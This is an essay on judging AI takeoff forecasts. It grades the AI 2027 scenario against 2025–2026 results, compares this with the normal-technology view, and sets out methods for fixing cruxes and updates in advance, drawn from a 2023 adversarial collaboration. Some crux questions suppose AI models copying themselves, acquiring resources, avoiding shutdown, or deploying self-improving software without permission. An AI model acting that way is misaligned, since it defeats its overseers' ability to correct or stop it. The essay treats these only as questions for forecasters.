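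Detail also makes the whole scenario improbable. If it contains 15 independent predictions and each is 70% likely, the chance that all come true is $0.7^{15}$, or about 0.5%. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when any particular one is unlikely. A few wrong details therefore shouldn't count for much against the general view behind the scenario.

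The scenario's dates were also earlier than most of its authors expected. Alexander, who helped write it, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Another author, commenting on the LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), wrote that the scenario was faster than their medians but close to the year they thought most likely, which was 2027 or 2028 for most of them.

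A scenario built by choosing the likeliest next step each time will usually reach its end too early, as other commenters on that post noted, because a step can overrun its expected time by much more than it can undercut it. Suppose a path to powerful AI has five steps, and each takes three months with probability 60% and nine months with probability 40%. Adding up the likeliest durations gives 15 months. But the chance that no step is slow is $0.6^5$, or about 8%, and the median total is 27 months.

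### The February 2026 grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. For each numerical prediction, it estimated a pace, where 1 means that events were on schedule and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast as in the scenario. It then grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the method. It summarised this as roughly 65%. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

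The coding benchmark was well behind schedule. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. The company's valuation had reached $500 billion by October 2025; in the scenario, this happens in June.

The pace for one important measure, uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research on AI software), came out at only about 17%, mainly because the authors had revised their estimate of uplift at the start. After they published the scenario, METR released the results of a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for April.

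Suppose a scenario starts with AI making research 10% faster, and this speedup doubles to 20% in a year. If the real speedup was 5% at the start and 10% a year later, it doubled on schedule but only just reached the scenario's starting point, so its graded pace is zero. One reply on the AI Futures Project blog called such grading arguably too harsh. It is harsh as a measure of growth, but overestimating the speedup is still a real error, because a takeoff driven by automated research can't begin until the speedup is large.

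If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It would then last about two years, compared with one in the scenario. The longer estimate applies the pace of 2025 to a period when AI does its own research, and none of the graded results is direct evidence about that period.

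A pace of 65% of the scenario's speed was still faster than Lifland's own median forecast implied. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while his median for that milestone was 2030. Reaching it in mid-2030 at a constant pace would mean moving at about 37% of the scenario's speed.

### One record, several verdicts

Counting each prediction separately, instead of combining categories, gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and most of their uncertainty was about how much ability a given amount of computing produces. That is a good reason, but the choice matters because a pace of 58% puts the start of takeoff in spring 2028, while 84% puts it in spring 2027.

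The forecast also came in two versions. METR's time horizon, explained below, was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

Results on a single benchmark can support different grades for the same scenario. According to the AI Futures Project, scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen 2.5 points by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted 13. *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September, and concluded that progress was "weeks, not months" behind the scenario. A commenter replied that scores had risen 12 points in six months, a third slower than the scenario's 15 points in five months. The commenter also doubted that the 82% should count, because the model had made many attempts at each problem and a scoring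 program had picked the best.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units like a thermometer's, so any statement about how much AI has improved depends on the measure. Comparing the dates on which AI reached a given score avoids some of this dependence, but someone still has to choose the scores and their weights.

An independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario used labels instead of speeds. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 27 of the 53, or 51%. That share rises to 61% without the predictions that are not yet testable, and to 87% without the emerging ones as well.

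The tracker's results are consistent with a pace of 65%, because a prediction can come true late and still count as confirmed. The tracker's author noticed that predictions about security risks were coming true earlier than predictions about general ability. In the scenario, an AI finds software flaws on a large scale in early 2027, but Anthropic reported about a year earlier that Claude Mythos Preview had done this.

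Many of the confirmed predictions could not have helped distinguish between two views. For example, the scenario describes AI companies writing documents that set out how their models should behave. Its authors admitted that this was already true when they published, so everyone should have given it a probability near 100%.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both relied heavily on the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR define as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This was around 50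 minutes in March 2025 and had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In the update, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at 4.5.

Part of the change came from Kokotajlo's judgement rather than from a measurement. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability, and he cut this to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that cut alone makes the predicted arrival about six months earlier.

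In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise may partly reflect the change in which predictions were counted. They conceded that China had not merged its AI projects as it did in the scenario, and that their largest numerical error was expecting the public to become much more concerned about AI.

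In November, uplift went from being one of the scenario's weakest measures to one on which events were ahead of the scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, close to $2^{0.8}$. They estimated that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

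The result also surprised them. Kokotajlo is the most aggressive forecaster among them, but less than three months earlier, even his version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo's median for this was the end of 2028.

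The evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. At the bottom of METR's range, the same conversion gives $1.3^{0.8}$, or about 1.2. But the finding matters more for takeoff than any benchmark score, because faster research is the mechanism behind the fast view. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

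METR's time-horizon results, published two weeks later, supported a different assessment of the scenario's accuracy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months, as in the old trend, it would have been only about six hours by then.

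Public models are well behind the scenario in the length of tasks they can complete. At the scenario's pace, they would have reached about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026, and at 80% reliability instead of 50%. Getting from 27 hours to 120 takes a little over two doublings, or nearly eight months at the current rate.

Measurement uncertainty probably isn't large enough to account for the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would raise 27 hours to 62 at most. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models needed little improvement to pass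 through that range. The growth since March 2025 came above that range, where longer tasks are harder for AI.

### What the normal-technology view predicts

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs inside them, which took decades. Similarly, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, an example from their recent work that Neely repeats in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026).

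The two groups have since written a joint article on their common ground for the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until there is strong AGI, that strong AGI arriving soon would not be normal, and that AI will probably max out most existing benchmarks before long. So strong AGI arriving soon would clearly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the scenario's predictions for 2025 hardly tested that view. A sceptic in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* likewise expected to disagree with the scenario only from 2027, when its AI begins to improve itself with little human help. Another participant wanted somebody to write an equally detailed slow scenario so that readers could compare two sets of numbers.

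*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) charts people's views by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. The three put themselves high on both axes. People who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles are high only on the first. Kapoor and his co-authors still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

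This is mostly a restatement, since the 2025 essay already compared AI to electricity. The central claim still has no date or rate. It could hold even if progress inside AI companies were very fast, as long as hospitals, courts and factories changed slowly.

Few results so far had clearly different probabilities under the two views. Both views fit high benchmark scores and the scenario's correct prediction that personal AI agents would struggle to find users in 2025. Fast growth in AI revenue fits slow adoption less well, though a new product can earn a lot before people reorganise their work around it. The scenario fits less well with METR's November tests, in which the models did poorly on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations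 useful. Kapoor said this did not surprise him. It may not have surprised the scenario's authors much either, as they had noted in February that AI was helping with coding but not much with the rest of AI research.

The acceleration at Anthropic is the best candidate. Suppose someone who found the scenario plausible gave such a speed-up by late 2026 a 40% chance, and someone who held the normal-technology view gave it 10%. If we knew the speed-up had happened, the likelihood ratio would be 4. But suppose investigators would report a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 20% of the time if it was not. The probability of a report is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% on the first view and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% on the second, so the ratio is only 1.7. Someone who holds the normal-technology view but expects the main obstacles to be outside the AI companies might also have given the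 speed-up 40%, and then the report would favor neither view.

### What stated forecasts add

A survey for 2025 by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the same quantities. Epoch AI reported these medians and results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
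| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

*AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on the coding benchmark by mid-2025, which was too high. The median participant in the table forecast 88% by December, which was also too high. Overestimating progress on this benchmark was a common mistake among people who follow AI closely, so the miss is weak evidence about *AI 2027* in particular.

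Survey participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. All three ratings went up. Multiplying the median estimates gives 11.7%, slightly worse than the 12.5% from answering 50% each time. A story in which the ratings simply rise could not be scored this way, because it gives no probabilities.

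In the survey, participants who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI warned that people with long timelines do not necessarily expect low scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades because he thinks benchmarks reveal less about real work than Lifland thinks they do. Even many correct benchmark forecasts might not settle that disagreement. Because 90% of participants expected human-level AI by 2040, the survey also included very few people who could have represented the normal-technology view.

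A forecast with a range allows a better comparison. In January 2026 Cotra forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her median, although METR has changed the tasks since she made the forecast.

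Her percentiles fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With a median of $m$ hours and a spread of $\sigma$, the probability density such a forecast gives to a result of $x$ hours is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln (x/m))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For Cotra, $m$ is 24 and $\sigma$ is about 0.61. If the year ended at 27 hours, her forecast would compare with some invented rivals as follows:

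| Rival forecast | Ratio in favor of Cotra's |
|---|---|
| Median 12 hours, same spread | 2.4 |
| Median 48 hours, same spread | 1.5 |
| Median 120 hours, same spread | 20 |
| Median 120 hours, twice the spread | 4 |

The last two rows use the three working weeks implied by the scenario's speed, leniently treated as a horizon at 50% reliability. The scenario gives no spread around that figure, so anyone scoring it has to assume one. The ratio against the scenario is 20 or 4, depending on the spread assumed.

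## Fixing questions and updates before the result

Scoring a result is much harder when someone has to guess what the two sides would have predicted, such as the spread around a scenario's dates or the chance of a given level of AI revenue before a fast takeoff. Both sides can avoid this by writing down their probabilities in advance. They should also write down what they would conclude from each outcome, since most arguments after a result are about what it means.

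### What each side writes down

Suppose Ann leans towards slow takeoff and Ben towards fast. They disagree about whether the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic will keep growing. They could fix a question in five steps:

1. They define the larger view. Ann and Ben use Christiano's growth test to tell fast takeoff from slow.
2. They choose an event, a deadline and a judge. The event is that METR publishes, by the end of 2028, a central estimate that some AI company is progressing at least five times as fast as it did before AI sped up its research.
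3. They list nearby outcomes that will not count, such as a company's own estimate, the top of METR's plausible range, or a speed-up in coding alone. They also agree to cancel the question if no company gives METR access.
4. Each gives a probability for the event.
5. Each gives a probability for fast takeoff now, if the event happens, and if it does not.

Their answers, which are invented, might look like this:

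| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 20% | 50% |
| Fast takeoff, as of now | 30% | 70% |
| Fast takeoff if the event happens | 54% | 80% |
| Fast takeoff if it does not | 24% | 60% |

By conservation of expected evidence, Ann's present belief must equal 0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 24% = 30%. Any three of the four numbers determine the fourth, so anyone can check her answers for consistency or work out a missing one, such as the update Christiano didn't state for a failure at the Olympiad.

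The answers also imply likelihood ratios. The event would multiply Ann's odds on fast takeoff by 2.7 and Ben's by 1.7, so Ann considers it stronger evidence than Ben does. They can argue about this before the deadline, while neither knows which answer will help their case. The event would favor Ben's forecast over Ann's by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favor Ann's by 1.6 to 1.

Each commitment closes off a particular kind of reinterpretation:

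| What someone might say afterwards | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| "I expected that all along." | The probability given for the event |
| "The underlying trend was smooth." | The measure and the judge named in the question |
| "Coding sped up tenfold, which comes to the same thing." | The list of outcomes that do not count |
| "That is not what fast takeoff means." | The written definition |
| "This has no bearing on takeoff." | The probabilities of fast takeoff given each outcome |

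The argument over EfficientZero would have been much shorter if Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed beforehand to compare systems only by how much experience each needed to reach the same score.

Ann could try to protect her view by saying that the event would raise her belief in fast takeoff only slightly, from 30% to 31%. But it could then fall only to 29.75% if the event did not happen, so she could not claim much support from that outcome.

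### The 2023 collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute tried much of this in April and May 2023, in a project about catastrophe rather than takeoff. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

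The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued online and held calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about whether some event would happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four longer questions. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

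The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap. The debate had little to do with even this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had started to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

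*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in Risk Analysis in December 2025, reports this collaboration and a second study. There too, the experts and forecasters kept roughly their initial long-term estimates.

Scholars who collaborate with their opponents on other subjects report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said there had been no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in this last group said they had learned when each side's intuition holds. Those collaborators could run experiments, whereas the forecasters were arguing about 2100.

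The dispute about catastrophe overlaps with the one about takeoff. Sceptics tend to expect gradual change and concerned experts more abrupt shifts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Both groups in the 2023 project thought AI that could outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields would very probably exist by 2100. But they gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future: the median was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones. Those are also common reasons for expecting a slow takeoff.

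### How far a question should move one person

Rosenberg and colleagues rated each crux by its value of information, which is how far a person should expect the answer to move their own belief. Let $U$ be the larger question and $C$ the crux, and let $D(p \,\|\, q)$ be the formula for average evidence used earlier to estimate how many bets would be enough, with $q$ now the belief before the answer and $p$ the belief after it. The value of information averages $D$ over the two answers:

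$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\, D\big(P(U \mid C) \,\|\, P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\, D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C) \,\|\, P(U)\big)$$

One example in the report is a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. This person gives the crux a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it does not. The first outcome is worth 0.178 bits and the second 0.008, so

$$\text{VOI} = 0.2 \times 0.178 + 0.8 \times 0.008 \approx 0.042 \text{ bits}$$

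(Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which give 0.0127.) A perfectly reliable answer to the larger question would give this person 0.81 bits, so the crux provides about 5.2% of the maximum. That is close to the median for concerned participants, which was 5.3% using each person's most informative crux.

For sceptics the corresponding figure was 9.5%, but this represents less information because someone who is already 99% sure has little left to learn. Suppose a sceptic at 1% would move to 3.37% if a crux with a 20% chance happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. The sceptic would gain only 0.008 bits on average. The updates Christiano announced for the Olympiad bet come to 0.011 bits about hard takeoff, a little over 1% of his maximum.

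A question can have a low value of information even if one of its answers would be alarming. If AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1.3%, about 13 times the earlier estimate. But the median sceptic gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance, so the question had almost no value on average.

Several popular topics made uninformative questions. For example, the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030. Each group's most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would update most if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would update most if alignment researchers (who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) became less worried.

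### How far a question should narrow a disagreement

A question that moves both people may still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should be once they know the answer. The disagreement between beliefs $a$ and $b$ is

$$J(a,b) = D(a \,\|\, b) + D(b \,\|\, a)$$

and the value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the average disagreement afterwards:

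$$\text{VOD} = J(a,b) - \big[\pi\, J(a_C, b_C) + (1-\pi)\, J(a_{\text{not } C}, b_{\text{not } C})\big]$$

The subscripts mark each person's belief after each answer. The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so $\pi$ is a compromise, found by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. A positive result means their beliefs should end up closer together, and a negative result means they should end up further apart.

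The leading crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
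| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes the compromise 22.2%. Learning the answer should then reduce their disagreement by about 5.35%. The report gives this as a drop from 22.7 points to 21.5, apparently by taking 5.35% off the gap in points, although the measure works on a logarithmic scale. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points.

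If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would be further apart than they are now. The gap is expected to narrow because METR is more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael less worried. That expectation also depends on giving weight to Blake's forecast of whether METR will find the abilities. Using only Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the gap should stay at 22.7 points on average, because Blake hardly moves either way and Yael cannot expect the evidence to lower Yael's own estimate.

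Other questions would probably widen the gap. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Shah, would halve their risk estimates by 2030. A concerned participant who put the risk at 30% would lower that to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. The sceptic paired with this participant put the risk at one in a billion and would not change that estimate either way. Both expected the researchers not to halve their estimates, so the question should increase the pair's disagreement by about 10%.

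### What a written commitment cannot prevent

One of the ten-minute questions has since been answered, or very nearly. The question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems, a Millennium Prize Problem or the Collatz conjecture. "Responsible" meant that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize Problem, so its proof in November 2026 presumably counts.

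The median concerned participant had given the proof a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%, so it favors the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if the proof happened and 23.75% if it did not. The sceptics' corresponding medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. Because both groups gave these forecasts in advance, neither as a whole can now present the proof as strong support for its view of catastrophe.

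However, the question treats a proof in 2026 the same as one in 2029, so a participant could reasonably say that the early date is what matters. Specifying a separate update for each year would have prevented this.

People may also fail to update the way they said they would. The median concerned participant thought the risk would be 20% if the US adopted at least four of 12 proposed AI policies by 2030, and about 23% if it did not. Yet several participants lowered their estimates during the project merely because politicians took an interest in AI. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency.

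Some announced updates are too unstable to hold anyone to. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters and 23% if it did not. When participants spent about an hour on the same question, the median with the disasters was 17%, so the disasters had become a reason to worry less. One person gave 90% and another 6%. The researchers dropped 13 answers, about 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent.

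Two people can read the same question and imagine different events. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that meets the criteria on a technicality. Their stated updates will differ even if they would react identically to any particular event. Detailed criteria and a list of exclusions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

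Other news will arrive before the deadline. If Ann has already moved from 30% to 45% on fast takeoff for other reasons, her promise to go to 54% no longer makes sense. She could instead commit to the ratio of 2.7, which would take her from 45% to 69%. But if the earlier news had already made the event more likely, using the full ratio would count the same evidence twice, so she would need to reduce it.

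Looking for a question that both sides accept can also lead them away from their main dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, explains that a theory may need auxiliary assumptions to make any prediction about a shared experiment. The theory's supporters then have little confidence in the prediction, and the experiment may test something peripheral to the theory. The Olympiad bet had the same weakness, and careful wording would not have fixed it.

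### Can one question settle a wide disagreement?

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people who disagree widely will not find a single question that brings them much closer. They argue that if such a question existed, those people would already disagree less.

Their report contains a counterexample. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Knowing whether it happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. So one question can account for nearly all of a wide disagreement, provided that the two people disagree just as widely about its answer.

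In general, if two people agree that the larger view has probability $u_1$ after one answer and $u_0$ after the other, the gap between them is

$$(p_b - p_a)(u_1 - u_0)$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are their forecasts for the crux. The second factor cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 39 points on the larger view requires a gap of at least 39 points on the crux. The authors' argument therefore needs a further premise, that people seldom disagree so much about near-term events, or soon stop once they notice.

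The 2023 data do not support that premise very well. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US would require AI systems to be tested before release, while the median sceptic gave 10%. But learning the answer would not have changed either group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The groups could disagree widely about the near term, but not on questions whose answers they thought important.

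Yael and Blake, the pair in the table, disagreed mostly about how dangerous AI would be with or without the METR finding. If Yael accepted Blake's 15% probability for the finding and changed nothing else, Yael's estimate of the risk would fall from 22.9% to 21.1%. Their disagreement about whether METR would find those abilities therefore accounts for less than 2 of the 22.7 points between them.

The paper's conclusion fits its participants, even though its argument for that conclusion is too strong. The sample was small, and the participants were chosen because they disagreed a great deal. A decisive question does exist for takeoff, because Christiano's test of a four-year doubling settles the matter by definition, but it is hard to find one that resolves early.

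The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that a shared list of questions can miss what people disagree about, because they often think in different terms. One remedy it describes is to put one's own probabilities into another person's model and see what results. Ben could do this with the steps in Ann's argument for slow takeoff, and he might find that they disagree about a step neither had thought to turn into a question.

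### Conditional trees

The 2023 participants gave no probabilities for combinations of cruxes, so nobody knows how they would react if several happened together. Another of the institute's methods can handle such combinations. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions, in which the probability of one event depends on whether others have happened. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Its main question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus then opened this question to the public, along with the four near-term indicators the study found most informative.

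A small tree for takeoff could add AI revenue to Ann's question about research speed. Suppose she thinks revenue has a 70% chance of passing $1 trillion a year by the end of 2028 if METR reports the fivefold speed-up, and a 30% chance if it does not. She would then commit to four possible endings:

| Fivefold speed-up | $1 trillion in revenue | Chance | Ann's belief in fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
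| Yes | Yes | 14% | 51% |
| Yes | No | 6% | 61% |
| No | Yes | 24% | 17% |
| No | No | 56% | 27% |

These still average to 30%. If both events happen, Ann has already decided how to weigh a result that favors fast takeoff against one that favors slow, and has allowed for the fact that the same AI models would produce both. But a full tree with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 endings, which is so much work that only a few questions can be included.

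### Questions for the takeoff views now

Some of the 2023 questions come close to takeoff. The ratios below compare the median forecasts of the two groups:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, the computing needed for the best result on a major benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 for concerned | 1.15 for sceptics |
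| By 2030, an AI unasked writes software better at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | 5 for concerned | 1.09 for sceptics |
| By 2070, world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 43% | 2% | 21.5 for concerned | 1.7 for sceptics |

The groups are a rough stand-in for the takeoff camps, and their forecasts date from spring 2023, so both groups would have to forecast again. The question about a 100-fold fall is the best of the three for this purpose, because such a sudden gain would be hard to reconcile with smooth progress in a field where many people work. Its criteria should require the same score before and after the fall, and exclude benchmarks that hardly anyone has worked on. The question about world output is less useful, because a slow takeoff would also produce growth above 15%.

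A better growth question, adapted from a bet that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, is whether world output will grow by more than 10% in a single year before it first doubles within a year. Christiano's slow takeoff must include at least one year of growth above 10% before that doubling, so if he still gives slow takeoff the reported 40%, he should give a yes at least 40%. Yudkowsky stated no probability. If he said 10%, a yes would favor Christiano's view by at least 4 to 1, and it could come years before the four-year doubling was complete.

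People who expect fast takeoff could commit to a probability that AI revenue will pass $3 trillion a year before takeoff. That would replace the range of ratios from 1.9 to 11 with one number.

The length of the final stretch bears most directly on the dispute. Lifland gives 30% and Davidson 25% to a takeoff of under a year, but they use different endpoints, so their forecasts cannot be scored against each other. Someone who expects slow takeoff would have to give a probability that Lifland's interval, from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, lasts under a year, and agree with him on who judges when it begins and ends.

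Ann and Ben's question about research speed could resolve sooner. With their invented answers, the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 26 if METR reported the speed-up and to 36 if it did not. The question's value of discrimination would be about 29% of their disagreement, over five times that of the METR crux in 2023. Real forecasters may well give answers that imply less convergence, as the participants in that project did.

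Christiano's forecast of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year already has a deadline, November 2027, but it is mostly about timelines rather than takeoff. It applies only if AI companies do not slow down, so anyone betting against it should first agree with him on how long a pause would cancel the bet.
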